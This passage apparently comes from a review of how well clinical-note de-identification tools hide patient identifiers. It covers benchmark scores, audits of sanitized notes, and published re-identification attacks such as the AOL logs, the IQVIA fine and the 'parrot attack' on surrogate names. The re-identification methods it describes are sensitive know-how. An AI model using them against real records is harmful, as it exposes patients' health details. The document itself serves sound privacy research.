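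All of these systems had trained on records much like the ones in the test. The 2016 CEGS N-GRID task is more informative because it also tested systems without such training. *De-identification of psychiatric intake records* (Stubbs, Filannino and Uzuner, 2017) describes two versions of the task. In one, nine teams ran their existing systems, unmodified, on 600 psychiatric intake records they had never seen, and the best F1 was 0.799. In the other, 15 teams first had two months to train on annotated records from the same collection, and the best F1 was 0.914.

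If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.799 would mean that the best unmodified system missed, mislabelled or only partly covered one identifier in five. After training, the figure would be about one in twelve. The gap has little to do with who took part, since Yogarajan and colleagues report that the same group, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, won both versions. On the unseen records, the fifth-best team scored only 0.527 and the seventh-best 0.186.

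A hospital that runs a finished tool on its own notes is in the same position as those nine teams, except that it has no answer key and so never learns its score. It may also face a harder task, because the psychiatric records came from Partners HealthCare, as did the 2006 and 2014 records. A system built on those earlier collections therefore faced a new specialty but not a new hospital network.

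Nobody outside the original challenge can now obtain those psychiatric records. Heider and Meystre (2024), in *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, attribute the withdrawal to privacy concerns. *Data Sets*, the download page of n2c2, which distributes the i2b2 collections, attributes it to limits set by an institutional review board, an ethics committee that approves research on patients. Neither source mentions an actual leak. The records were withdrawn even though trained annotators had marked identifiers by hand and the organisers had replaced every marked identifier with a fake. Without the records, no new team can repeat the 2016 comparison.

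### Moving a tool to another hospital

In *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019) measured how a neural network's performance changes on notes from a different hospital. They trained it on about 1,000 of the 2014 records. Its strict F1 was 0.955 on other records from the same collection and 0.857 on 200 notes from the University of Florida.

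To recover the loss, they added simple grammatical features and dictionaries, including names of people at the Florida hospital, which raised the score to 0.874. Further training on 233 annotated Florida notes raised it to 0.929. A model with the same features trained only on those 233 notes scored 0.920, well above the one trained on four times as many notes from elsewhere. For a hospital, a few hundred of its own annotated notes are therefore more useful than a large public collection.

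Training on local notes may not help with identifiers that are rare in those notes. The best Florida model found none of the four web and email addresses in the test notes, because the training notes contained hardly any. Ferrández and colleagues found a similar problem with patient names. They tested two machine-learning tools trained on the 2006 records, which found at most 49% of the identifiers in veterans' notes, even when partial matches counted. This was partly because the annotators of the veterans' notes used a different definition of PHI, which included generic phrases such as "the clinic". But that doesn't explain why the tools found only 51% and 54% of patient names. Training on the veterans' notes raised the better tool's overall recall to 76%, but both tools still found only 51% of patient names, perhaps because the training notes contained only 206. Two rule-based tools with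 large name dictionaries found 98% and 99% of names, but only when partial matches counted.

### Six tools on the same notes

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because developers tend to choose different records, categories and matching rules. Heider and Meystre removed those differences by scoring six freely available tools with one program. They used the 2006, 2014 and 2016 collections and 728 notes from their own institution, the Medical University of South Carolina, and didn't retrain any of the tools.

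No tool was best everywhere. Average recall for names across the four collections was 48.8% for deid, 66.9% for MIST, 84.1% for NeuroNER, 88.1% for the US National Library of Medicine's Scrubber and 95.9% for CliniDeID, which both authors had earlier worked on.

The tool in last place is a version of the scanner that Neamatullah and colleagues built, which had found an estimated 94% of identifiers in new nursing notes from the hospital where it was developed. The two figures cover different categories of identifier, so they don't measure a simple decline, but the scanner's list of that hospital's patients and staff is no use on another hospital's notes. Heider and Meystre also found that the tool usually detected a name but marked too little of it, so it scored much higher when partial matches counted than when it had to mark the whole name.

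MIST and NeuroNER had lower recall for patients' names than for doctors' and nurses' names. Some of the patients' names counted as missed were only mislabelled as staff names, which would not expose anyone, but mislabelling did not account for the whole gap. An overall score will make any tool with this weakness look safer for patients than it is.

### Whose names the tools miss

An average score can also hide differences between groups of patients. *In the name of fairness* (Xiao et al., 2023) tested nine tools for such differences by inserting names into 100 templates that imitate clinical notes, so that only the name changed within each template. The names varied in the gender and race associated with them, how popular they were and the decade in which they were popular. Most of the tools showed statistically significant gaps along most of these dimensions. The tools also had trouble with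 names that double as ordinary words.

The 2006 records could not have revealed such gaps, since nobody can say which group a name like "Girresnet, Diedreo A." belongs to. Even records with realistic surrogates only test the mix of names the organisers chose. A hospital whose patients have different names needs to test those names itself. This takes little work with templates, because annotators don't have to read real notes.

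### Counting people instead of mentions

The clinical benchmarks measure whether a program found the listed items, while the Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB) comes closer to measuring whether it protected a person. Pilán and colleagues built TAB from 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They needed no surrogates because the court had already published the judgments with names. For each judgment, annotators took one person to protect and decided which phrases would have to be hidden. They marked each phrase as a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier and linked phrases that referred to the same thing.

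Those links let TAB require that a program mask every mention of an identifier. If a judgment names the applicant forty times and the program masks thirty-nine, ordinary recall is 97.5%, but under TAB's rule the program has failed to hide the applicant's name.

TAB also reports recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. In the Halvorsen note, a program gets the same ordinary recall whether it misses "Carl" or "Mrs Halvorsen". Its recall for direct identifiers is 100% if it misses "Carl" but 50% if it misses "Mrs Halvorsen", because it has then hidden the record number but not the patient's name.

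This approach relies on annotators to judge whether a phrase could help to identify someone, and TAB's annotators sometimes disagreed about the same document. It also still scores a program by what it masked, not by what a reader could work out, and Oh and colleagues found a wide gap between the two in judgments from the same court. Researchers have since run linkage attacks on TAB itself.

### Language models and MedDeID

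In a Belgian study, *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) tested two small Dutch-language models of the same design on real notes. They trained one on 4,470 annotated notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other only on notes written with a large language model's help. They measured recall by character, leaving out spaces, titles and other marks that identify nobody.

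| System | Recall on 300 hospital notes | Recall on 100 primary-care notes |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on hospital notes | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Model trained on synthetic notes | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, a general language model | 84.2% | 60.8% |
| DEDUCE, an older rule-based Dutch tool | 75.9% | 57.2% |

The hospital-trained model did about as well on the hospital notes as the two physicians who annotated them, whose recall against the final answer key was 98.8% and 98.5%. Hellemans and colleagues decline to call the model equal to the physicians because the physicians helped write that key.

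Every system in the table did worse on the primary-care notes. This repeats the 2016 result, ten years later and with better models. The average primary-care note contained 40 marked identifiers, compared with 14 in a hospital note, so a recall of 87% to 90% leaves roughly four or five identifiers' worth of text in each primary-care note. Many of those will be dates or places, since the annotators marked far more than patients' names. A single physician annotated the primary-care notes, so some of the drop may come from that person's decisions.

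The model that had never seen a real note did better in the new setting, probably because its training text came in more varied formats. Hellemans and colleagues changed one feature of the test notes at a time and found that different names made no significant difference to either model, but different formats did. When patients' names were written in another format, the hospital-trained model's recall on the synthetic test notes fell by 19.2 percentage points, apparently because it had learned to rely on the hospital's formats. No change lowered the synthetic-trained model's recall by more than 4.6 points.

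The result for Qwen3-8B is weak evidence about language models in general, because the model is small and Hellemans and colleagues put little effort into its prompt. They cite a recall of 99.24% for LLM-Anonymizer, which used a model almost nine times as large on German letters. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger and would probably also do better, but using one through a cloud service means sending unsanitized notes outside the hospital. Running a model locally can be slow. Even Qwen3-8B took over three hours to process the 300 hospital notes, compared with 18 seconds for the hospital-trained model on the same hardware.

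MedDeID's English model had the highest recall of seven systems on two public benchmarks, at 99.7% and 98.9%. But both benchmarks and the model's training data are entirely synthetic, so these scores are not evidence about real English notes. One of the benchmarks doesn't mark ages below 90, so hiding such an age counted as damage to harmless text. The measured damage was 6.2% of that text with those ages included and 0.9% without them.

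### What a good score is worth

The case for benchmarks is strong because anyone with access to the same records can repeat a test, compare two tools on equal terms, or change one feature and see what fails. Such tests revealed faults in how deid handled names and how the Antwerp model handled formats. A hospital that only inspected its own output might never have noticed them.

A bad score is also more useful than a good one. A hospital can rule out a tool without further testing if it misses half the names in notes from four collections, but when a tool finds 99% of the names in one collection, the hospital still has to find out whether its own notes are similar.

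There is also no agreed score at which a tool becomes safe. Yogarajan and colleagues call 95% the usual rule of thumb. Ferrández and colleagues wrote that no accepted objective standard existed, and set their own targets of 95% recall for patient names and social security numbers and 85% for everything else. As calculated earlier, 95% recall can still leave a leak in about a third of documents.

Paraphrased text causes a more basic problem. All of these rules compare marked positions in the original with what the program removed from them, and a paraphrase doesn't keep those positions. A tester can still search the paraphrase for every string that the annotators marked, but the paraphrased Halvorsen note would get a perfect score on that test even though it still mentions the disease and the fall from the stage.

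## Audits and known failures of released text

A benchmark score measures how well a sanitizer did on test documents. Hospitals also need to check the text they are about to send out, and some leave that to a second program. *Morpheus*, an October 2026 study, measured how much one such program catches. Its developers believe this was the first published measurement of its kind.

### A final scanner on Greek discharge notes

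The Morpheus software sanitizes Greek discharge notes on a hospital computer so that an outside language model can extract research data from them. It replaces names, addresses and numbers with surrogates and shifts the dates. A separate scanner then checks the sanitized text. If it finds anything that looks like an identifier that the sanitizer did not insert, the software holds the note for a person to review. Other notes can be sent without review.

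The developers tested both programs on 500 synthetic notes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the patients and their histories, but the page layouts and the hospitals were real. The notes contained 7,937 identifiers, and the sanitizer removed 96.59% of them. The remaining 271 were spread over 210 notes, so 42% of the notes still contained at least one. The scanner flagged 2 of the 271.

The scanner missed most of the 271 leaks because only seven were of a type it looks for. It searches for text with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, postcodes and labelled street addresses, and hospital names have no such format. It caught both of the leaked phone numbers, which belonged to patients' relatives. It missed two postcodes because they appeared without the label or town name its rule requires. It also missed three street addresses because a rule it shares with the sanitizer did not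 include the label in front of them.

The shared rule is a small example of two checks failing together. The developers had tried to prevent this by keeping the sanitizer's list of Greek hospitals away from the scanner, but without a list the scanner can't recognise a hospital's name. A hospital could fix this particular problem by searching its outgoing notes for its own name and address.

A clean result from this scanner is almost no evidence that a note is free of leaks in general. The scanner caught a leak in at most two of the 210 leaking notes, or about 1%. If it passed 300 notes, the upper bound on the leak rate would be above 100%, using $3/(ns)$ with $n = 300$ notes and a catch rate $s$ of at most 2/210. It caught both of the leaked phone numbers, but with only two cases, its true catch rate for phone numbers could be as low as 16%.

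How serious the leaks were depends on what one counts:

| What remained in the note | Notes, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Any listed identifier, or part of one | 210 (42%) |
| Something identifying a hospital | 180 (36%) |
| Something linked to the patient | 52 (10.4%) |
| A complete value linked to the patient | 3 (0.6%) |
| The patient's own full name, phone number, date of birth, hospital number or social security number | 0 |

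Of the 271 leaks, 199 concerned a hospital, mostly through its letterhead, and the developers point out that Safe Harbor does not require removing that. Another 55 were partial dates, mostly a month and a year, which Safe Harbor treats more strictly. The zero in the last row slightly understates the leakage, because one of the three complete values was a companion's surname, the feminine form of the patient's family name. A Greek reader could work out the patient's surname from it.

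### Why the independence formula seemed to work

The notes contained 15.9 identifiers on average. If the sanitizer missed each one independently and with the same probability, the formula $1 - r^k$ predicts leaks in

$$1 - 0.9659^{15.9} \approx 42\%$$

of notes, which is what the developers observed. It would be easy to conclude that the misses really were independent.

But the formula also assumes that all identifiers are equally hard to find, and recall actually ranged from 72.9% for hospital names to 100% for clinicians' names and dates of birth. Using each category's own recall, while still assuming independence, raises the prediction to about 45%. Clustering has the opposite effect, because the 72 patient-linked leaks fell in only 52 notes instead of the roughly 67 expected from random scattering. The simple formula ignores both effects, which happened to roughly cancel out in this test.

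The number of leaking notes also doesn't show whether a sanitizer repeatedly misses the same hospital's name, which is the kind of dependence that matters most to a hospital. A hospital's name appears about once per note, so a sanitizer that fails on the same letterhead every time produces one leak in each of many notes, just as unrelated errors could. The Greek results show signs of this. Two hospitals that go by short brand names accounted for 22 of the 141 leaked hospital names, and a third, whose acronym the software removed while leaving the full name beside it, accounted for another 11. The 42% is an average over the mix of hospitals in the test, so one hospital might find leaks in most of its notes and another in hardly any.

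### An audit that found no leaks

Auditors reached a much more reassuring result at the University of California, San Francisco. Through its Philter system, more than 600 researchers have gained access to over 130 million sanitized notes from 2.75 million patients without further ethics review. According to Hellemans and colleagues, the external auditors who certified the system found no remaining identifiers in the 17 categories that US law lists besides dates. The auditors estimated that shifted dates still put fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk, which would be fewer than 690 people. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days preserves the gaps between visits, so someone who knows the real dates of a patient's visits could look for the same pattern.

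Hellemans and colleagues cite this audit only briefly and don't give its sample size or method, so its result of zero is hard to interpret. If the auditors read 3,000 notes and overlooked nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of notes that leak, or 130,000 of the 130 million.

The auditors' count of zero leaks is also somewhat surprising. *Morpheus* cites an earlier published test in which Philter found 99.5% of identifying words in its own hospital's notes. At that rate, if misses are independent, auditors should find leaks in about 4% of notes that contain eight such words. The certified version may have been much better than the one tested earlier. Otherwise, the auditors either read very few notes or counted leaks differently.

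Differences in counting explain much of the gap between San Francisco and the Greek study. If dates and hospital names and addresses are not counted, the Greek sanitizer left 17 leaks, in at most 3.4% of notes. Philter also removes more harmless text than the Greek sanitizer. Its reported precision was 78%, so more than a fifth of what it flagged was not identifying.

For *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, a Japanese team checked 400 sanitized narratives from hospital records and found no names, addresses, phone numbers or patient numbers. The team described this as a sanity check, not a measurement of recall. Finding no leaks in a random sample of that size is still consistent with a leak rate of up to 0.75%, by the rule of three.

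### Psychiatric notes in London

Fernandes, Cloete and colleagues (2013) tested the Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS), which lets researchers search the psychiatric records of more than 200,000 patients in south London. Their paper, *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register*, describes the audit in enough detail to show how much the result depends on definitions.

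The CRIS software collects each patient's name, date of birth, address and other details from dedicated fields of the record. It then masks those details, in various formats, wherever they appear in that patient's notes. This works well for a name like "Mark", which a general-purpose tool might mistake for an ordinary word. But the software can't mask a misspelt surname, or a nickname that nobody entered in the right field.

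Fernandes and colleagues compared 500 masked notes with the originals and reported a recall of 97.6%. That figure seems to include misspelt and never-entered identifiers, although they write that they excluded these from the test because the software was not designed to catch them. The 89 misses they report were 63 misspellings and 26 details that staff had not entered. Excluding them would have raised recall to 100%, which would have shown only that the software masks what is on its list.

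In a separate test that counted only first and last names, the software missed 22 of 191 names in 20 other notes, a recall of 88.5%. Twenty notes are too few to establish whether names are harder for the software to detect, but the result is a reason not to rely on the higher figure alone.

The researchers also counted potential breaches. Two committees that oversaw the register had decided that a single leaked detail would not endanger a patient, and defined a breach as three or more leaked details about the same person. Only one of the 500 notes met this definition. It contained a misspelt surname, a postcode and a line of an address. If no other note contained three leaked details, the 89 leaks were spread over between 44 and 87 notes. So 0.2% of the notes failed by the committees' definition, but between 9% and 17% failed if one leak counts as a failure.

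Researchers who use CRIS usually read many notes about the same patient, so Fernandes and colleagues also read about 20 consecutive notes for each of 50 patients. They found no breaches by the committees' definition. But after 12 notes about one man, they had seen his misspelt surname, his prison reference number and a phone number for contacting him in prison. The software had no rule for prison details, and the team did not count this as a breach, although a prison number identifies someone as surely as a hospital number does. A program that checked each note separately against the same list of identifiers would also have missed these details.

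One of the most useful checks by Fernandes and colleagues took little effort. It worked because it targeted a known weakness of the software, which can't mask a date of birth that is missing from its field. For 517 patients, that field had no valid date. They searched those patients' letters for the words "date of birth", found seven records that needed correcting, and asked staff to fill in the field. A random sample of 500 notes would probably have missed all seven.

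The register relies on its access rules to protect patients whom a researcher might recognise from the news, however well the software masks their notes. Researchers need approval for each project, must work inside the hospital's network and have a duty of confidentiality. Staff check the researchers' searches every week.

### Fourteen published attacks

Auditors can find leaked details, but they rarely test whether anyone could use them to identify a patient. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, looked for actual cases of re-identification. They found 14 attacks, six of them on health data, in articles indexed up to October 2010. The attackers identified an average of 26% of records across all attacks and 34% in those on health data. The 95% confidence intervals were very wide, at 5% to 48% for all attacks and 0% to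 74% for those on health data.

Those averages don't estimate the risk to any particular person, because the attackers had different goals. In the best-known case, a researcher bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and used it to find the Massachusetts governor's record in an insurance database. The review counts this as 1 record out of 135,000, a success rate of 0.0007%, even though the researcher wanted only that record and found it. In another case, an expert witness in a lawsuit identified 18 of 20 people from a cancer registry.

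Only two of the 14 data sets met a recognised de-identification standard. The voter-list attack, for example, worked because the insurance database still contained full dates of birth and five-digit ZIP codes, both of which Safe Harbor forbids.

In one of the two exceptions, researchers matched UK census records against a household survey. They found 219 unique matches, of which the review lists only eight as confirmed. In the other, the US health department commissioned a test of data that met the Safe Harbor standard. The testers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%. With only two successes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.05%.

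This is decent evidence that following a standard helps, but weak evidence about free text, because the attacks that El Emam and colleagues describe in detail used insurance claims, a disease registry, film ratings and search queries. Such tables don't contain narrative details, such as a patient's fall from a stage. The result is also more than 15 years old, and attackers now have more public data and much better software. El Emam and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say how well de-identification works.

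### AOL's search logs

One of the 14 attacks did involve text that ordinary people had typed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of more than 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a code but leaving the queries unchanged. New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches, which included her town's name and her own.

AOL released the queries without sanitizing them, so the case doesn't show that sanitization fails. An entity recogniser would probably have flagged many of the names and towns. But AOL also labelled all of a user's queries with the same code, so anyone could collect everything that person had searched for. Hundreds of queries about one person's town, family and illnesses may well identify that person, even after software has removed every name.

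El Emam and colleagues report that, as a result, AOL's chief technology officer left, and the company dismissed the person responsible for the release and stopped publishing such data. Their review records the attack as 1 person identified out of 657,000, but the reporters needed only one person for their story. Nobody knows how many others were or could have been identified.

### Italy's fine on IQVIA

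A recent Italian case involved both a persistent code and unchecked free text. In October 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €7 million fine against IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of a group that analyses health data for drug companies and others. The company held records on about a million patients of 800 family doctors and described the data as anonymous.

The authority disagreed, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026). Each patient had a code that stayed the same over time, and the database linked it to the patient's year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions, examinations and location. The authority found that someone could use this combination to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means.

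Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that IQVIA had commissioned two assessments from another firm in its group, and that both rated the risk as low. IQVIA relied partly on a score based on k-anonymity. The authority replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes in a record, so a person may still stand out on the others.

The database also contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, together with health information for about 3,080 of them. imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) lists names, tax codes, addresses and contact details among the identifiers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* that an add-on to the doctors' software, installed on IQVIA's commission, extracted the records and sent them to the company. The identifiers remained because, according to Hennis, doctors had typed them into free-text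 fields, the add-on did not remove them, and IQVIA had not verified what the add-on extracted.

These patients made up about 0.34% of the database. A random sample of 300 complete patient records would have had a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,000 would have had a 97% chance. A few weeks of reading would probably have exposed the leak. A k-anonymity score calculated from columns such as age and sex can't detect a name in a comment field.

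The case is weaker evidence about actual re-identification, because the authority based its finding about the codes on what someone could do with them and did not need to show that anyone had tried. IQVIA has also reserved the right to appeal, as Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports. Its French sister company was fined separately in May 2026, for €5 million, which CNIL's *Health data* (2026) attributes in particular to a failure to respect safeguards for its health data warehouses.

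### Attacks that nobody reports

Cases like these reveal problems that a benchmark is unlikely to include, such as a field that nobody thought to filter. They also show what happens to people and companies afterwards. But they are a poor guide to how often re-identification happens, because we only learn of an attack if someone notices it and publishes it.

It isn't clear which way unreported attacks distort the published record. Researchers have little reason to attack well-protected data and may not bother to write up a failure, which makes published success rates too high. But people who re-identify patients for gain keep quiet about it, and an organisation whose data they exploited may do the same. El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a success rate of 10% would be enough to pull the average significantly below 26%, and they considered that many hidden studies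 plausible.

They also repeat an anecdote about a banker who used confidential details from loan applications to identify customers in a cancer registry. If the anecdote is true, the banker had better auxiliary information than most researchers have and no reason to report the matches.

The rule of three applies here too. If each successful attack has a probability $d$ of becoming public, independently of the others, a hospital that has never heard of one can put an upper bound of about $3/d$ on the number of successful attacks. If one in 20 becomes public, the hospital can rule out more than about 60, but not 20 or 30. Nobody has a good estimate of $d$, but it is probably very low for the simplest kind of attack, in which an authorised reader recognises someone they know. The weekly checks at CRIS can catch a researcher who searches for a neighbour by name, but not one who opens a note for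 an approved project and realises that it is about the neighbour.

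## Experiments on spotting missed identifiers among fake ones

Hiding in plain sight protects patients from a leak only if readers can't tell the real name from the surrogates. Their chance of guessing it depends on how many surrogates there are.

Suppose a long clinic letter names ten people and the software misses one, the patient's husband Carl. With placeholders, the letter contains nine copies of [PERSON] and one Carl. With surrogates, it contains these first names:

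> Joan, Miriam, Devon, Pavel, Carl, Teresa, Hugh, Anita, Stefan, Lorna

A reader who picks one of the ten names at random has a one in ten chance of being right. Marking all ten would include Carl but wouldn't show which name is real. In general, the chance that a random guess is right equals the share of identifiers in the text that are leaks, which is about 1 in 100 at 99% recall. The reader also doesn't know whether the letter contains a leak.

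Carl's name is still in the letter, though, and someone who knows the family may recognise it. Surrogates also hinder automated checks, because a scanner that looks for names finds the surrogates as well as any real names that were missed. The hospital can solve this by keeping a list of the surrogates it inserted and examining only the names not on it. An outside auditor without that list has to guess which names are real, as any other reader would.

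### What readers found

Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2012) ran the first test in *Hiding in plain sight*. Two trained chart abstractors and an informaticist read 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes, and they failed to spot about 90% of the real identifiers left among the fake ones. If that held in general, a sanitizer that finds 94% of identifiers would expose only a tenth of the remaining 6%, for an effective recall of 99.4%.

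One of the researchers later gave a breakdown for two of the readers, in the slides of Malin (2014), *Enabling Oncology Research Through De-identification*. The team had deliberately weakened the sanitizer, which missed 47 of 323 patient identifiers, so blind guesses would have been right 15% of the time. One reader made seven guesses, all wrong. The other made 62, of which six were right, slightly worse than chance. But that second reader found four of the six leaked patient names, in only 12 guesses. Six names are far too few for a reliable rate, but they are the leaks that matter most, and the 90% average gives no hint of the problem. (The slides mention about 130 oncology notes where the paper has 31, so the breakdown may not match the published sample exactly.)

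In 2020, the same group ran a second test that was larger and more adversarial. Four readers made what the researchers called aggressive attacks on 200 notes from two healthcare settings. Two worked at the institution the notes came from, and two were outsiders. On average, the readers found 27% of the leaks, and 37% of their guesses were right.

| Type of identifier | Leaks found | Guesses that were right |
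|---|---|---|
| Patient names | 23% | 57% |
| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Organisations | 45% | 55% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Patients' ages | 9% | 37% |

At that rate, a sanitizer with 94% recall has an effective recall of 98.4%, and it would need about 96.3% recall to reach an effective 99%. The average understates the risk to patient names. Readers overlooked most of them, but when they picked one out, they were right more than half the time, which is good enough for an attacker who is willing to target any patient.

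Insiders found 32% of the leaks and outsiders 22%. A French experiment found a much wider gap between readers. Grouin, Griffon and Névéol (2015), in *Is it possible to recover personal health information*, gave six people 60 hospital notes, including some chosen because the sanitizer was likely to fail on them. About one identifier in ten was real. They told the three readers new to the project that imperfect software had replaced twelve types of identifier, and to mark anything that looked original.

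| Reader | Leaks found | Marks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who knew both the software and the records | 50% | 62% |
| The other developer | 46% | 23% |
| Clinician at the hospital | 20% | 61% |
| First outside researcher | 15% | 54% |
| Second outside researcher | 2% | 4% |
| Third outside researcher | 0% | 0% |

If the hospital had tested these notes on only the last two readers, it would have concluded that the surrogates worked almost perfectly. Some of the clues were ordinary details. For example, one note said that the patient had two children in Marseille and one in Corsica, and both developers correctly judged that those places were real. Leaks seemed harder to spot when the surrogate towns and hospitals came from the same part of France as the real ones.

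None of the six could name a patient using the notes and the public internet. But the clinician also had access to the hospital's record system, and found two patients there by searching for approximate dates of stay and diagnosis codes. One search took 20 minutes and the other took 30. Both patients had several notes in the collection. Some leaked dates and a knowledge of medical coding were enough to find them without a leaked name.

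Hospitals already use surrogates routinely. In *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, Callahan, Ashley and colleagues (2023) describe a research database with records of more than 3.4 million patients and write that surrogates ensure nobody can tell which names are original. The reader tests don't support a claim that strong. Stanford's software matched surrogates to the gender of the original name but not to its ethnicity. If a note mentions a Vietnamese interpreter, a leaked Vietnamese surname may well stand out among surrogates chosen without regard to ethnicity.

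### The parrot attack

In 2019 the group also tested a software-based attack on 800 outpatient notes from a large health system in Washington State. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the released notes, trained a detector on those marks, and ran it on the other half. The researchers called this a parrot attack because the attacker copies what the hospital did.

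It works because most of the marked identifiers are surrogates, which appear only where the original sanitizer found an identifier. A detector trained on them learns to recognise the kinds of identifier the sanitizer could recognise, and tends to miss the kinds the sanitizer missed. If something looks like an identifier to a person but the detector doesn't flag it, the sanitizer probably missed it too.

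The attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 leaks (68%), leaving about a third hidden, and mistook 191 surrogates for leaks, so about 52% of the guesses were right. The readers in the 2020 test found 27% of the leaks, and 37% of their guesses were right. The two tests used different notes, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

Two programs that miss the same identifiers are poor checks on each other, and in the parrot attack, the attacker exploits that overlap. The main work in 2019 was marking 400 notes by hand, much of which a language model could probably do now. In 2026, researchers compared how well surrogates and placeholders protect against machine attackers.

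### Changing the fake name partway through

The example with ten names assumed ten different people. A missed name is much harder to hide when one person's name occurs ten times, because most software uses one surrogate per person throughout a document to keep the text readable. If the software misses one mention of Halvorsen, the reader sees Pettersen nine times and Halvorsen once, and the name that appears only once is the real one.

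Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, propose changing the surrogate at random within the document. At each mention, their program has an even chance of repeating the last surrogate or drawing a new one. A process like this, in which the next step depends only on the current state, is a Markov chain. Here is what a reader might see if the software missed the seventh of ten mentions:

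| Method | Names in the released note |
|---|---|
| Same surrogate throughout | Pettersen six times, Halvorsen, Pettersen three times |
| New surrogate every time | Doyle, Amin, Lund, Reyes, Castellano, Whitby, Halvorsen, Osei, Brandt, Hale |
| Markov chain | Pettersen, Pettersen, Doyle, Lund, Lund, Lund, Halvorsen, Amin, Amin, Reyes |

With the second and third methods, Osborne and colleagues count a document as leaking if the real name appears more often than the most repeated surrogate. In the last row Lund appears three times, so the software could miss up to three mentions of Halvorsen without the document counting as leaking. With a new surrogate every time, two misses would count as a leak. With the same surrogate throughout, they treat any miss as a leak.

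They simulated misses on hospital notes from Alabama. When the software missed 0.1% of identifiers, 27.1% of documents leaked with the same surrogate used throughout, compared with 0.1% with the Markov chain. At a miss rate of 5%, the shares were 94.2% and 57.7%. (The paper's abstract gives this miss rate as 0.5%, which appears to be a misprint.) Leaks were this common because the average document contained almost 400 identifiers of the most serious kinds, such as patient names and record numbers.

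These figures come from a counting rule, but a real reader has clues besides how often a name appears. Osborne and colleagues did not test the method on human readers or against a parrot attack, and they say both tests would be useful.

The simulation also generated misses at random, whereas real sanitizers often miss the same name repeatedly. For example, if the software doesn't recognise Halvorsen as a name, it might miss all ten mentions in a note. Those ten mentions look normal if every other person in the note has one fixed surrogate. They look suspicious if the other names keep changing, because the Markov chain would use the same surrogate ten times in a row only about once in 512 tries. The method therefore helps hide occasional misses but can make systematic ones easier to spot.

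It also makes the note stranger to read. A language model trained for the task still distinguished the patient's conditions from a relative's about as accurately as before, but some older tools gave slightly different results on the altered text.

### When the fake person exists

Surrogates, unlike placeholders, may happen to match a real person. Farrow, Wilde and colleagues (2022), in *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data*, measured this risk for iCAIRD, a Scottish research programme on AI in medical diagnosis. They replaced the details of 169,964 patients, compared the results with real patients from the same region, and found 94 possible matches (0.06%). Of those, 85 matched on gender, date of birth and postcode, and eight matched on full name and either date of birth or postcode.

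Such a match could lead someone to attribute a patient's illness to a stranger, so the low rate is good news. But it is not evidence of whether readers can spot leaks, because Farrow and colleagues compared separate data fields rather than sentences in notes, used no human readers, and had not yet measured how many identifiers the software missed.

### Doctors reading about their own patients

Even perfect surrogates leave the medical details intact, and a doctor might recognise a patient from those alone. Meystre, Shen and colleagues tested this at a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City in *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?* (2014). They sanitized the discharge summaries of 86 patients who had stayed there one to three months before the study began. Nineteen physicians who had recently worked in the same department read the summaries in 188 interviews. Three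 physicians thought they recognised a total of four patients from details such as a procedure or a scan, but none of the identifications was confirmed.

This result is less encouraging than it sounds. Even with ideal readers, no successes among 86 patients would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 3.5%, by the rule of three. The readers were not ideal, because some of the junior doctors had spent only two weeks of the previous six months in the department and may never have met the patients they read about. In two of the five claims, the doctor could not remember the patient's name, so nobody could check whether the claim was correct. A doctor in that position could still look the patient up.

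Grouin and colleagues suggest that a patient's friends and relatives might do no better than these doctors. That seems doubtful, because a hospital doctor sees many patients with similar illnesses, while the teacher who saw Ruth Halvorsen fall off the stage has probably never seen anyone else do so.

### Is a test without an intruder valid?

*No Intruder, no Validity* (Mozes and Kleinberg, 2021) argues that any evaluation of text anonymisation must include people who try to identify someone. Measuring recall can't replace this, because one missed detail can identify a person even when the software removes all the others. In one example, software removes a politician's name, office, country and dates but leaves the nickname "Iron Lady". The software would score well, but anyone who knew the nickname could still identify Margaret Thatcher.

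Mozes and Kleinberg propose the motivated intruder test, which the UK's data protection regulator recommends. The intruder may use a search engine and other public sources but has no specialist or private knowledge. They suggest recruiting intruders online and reporting the share of attempts that succeed. Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022), in *Textwash*, tested their own tool this way, using descriptions of famous, less famous and invented people. In what the developers considered realistic uses of the tool, participants identified between 1.01% and 2.01% of the people described.

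The argument is right about what a recall score leaves out, but human tests are usually too small to measure a low risk. d'Entremont and colleagues ran a much larger test on the search data that Alphabet has to share with its rivals. They built profiles of 98,501 real people from public sources, looked for their searches in the data, and had Google check the suspected matches. They correctly identified 0.094%, or about 93 people. If a hospital's notes carried the same risk, a test on 86 patients would identify nobody 92% of the time, and a test on 1,000 would still identify nobody 39% of the time.

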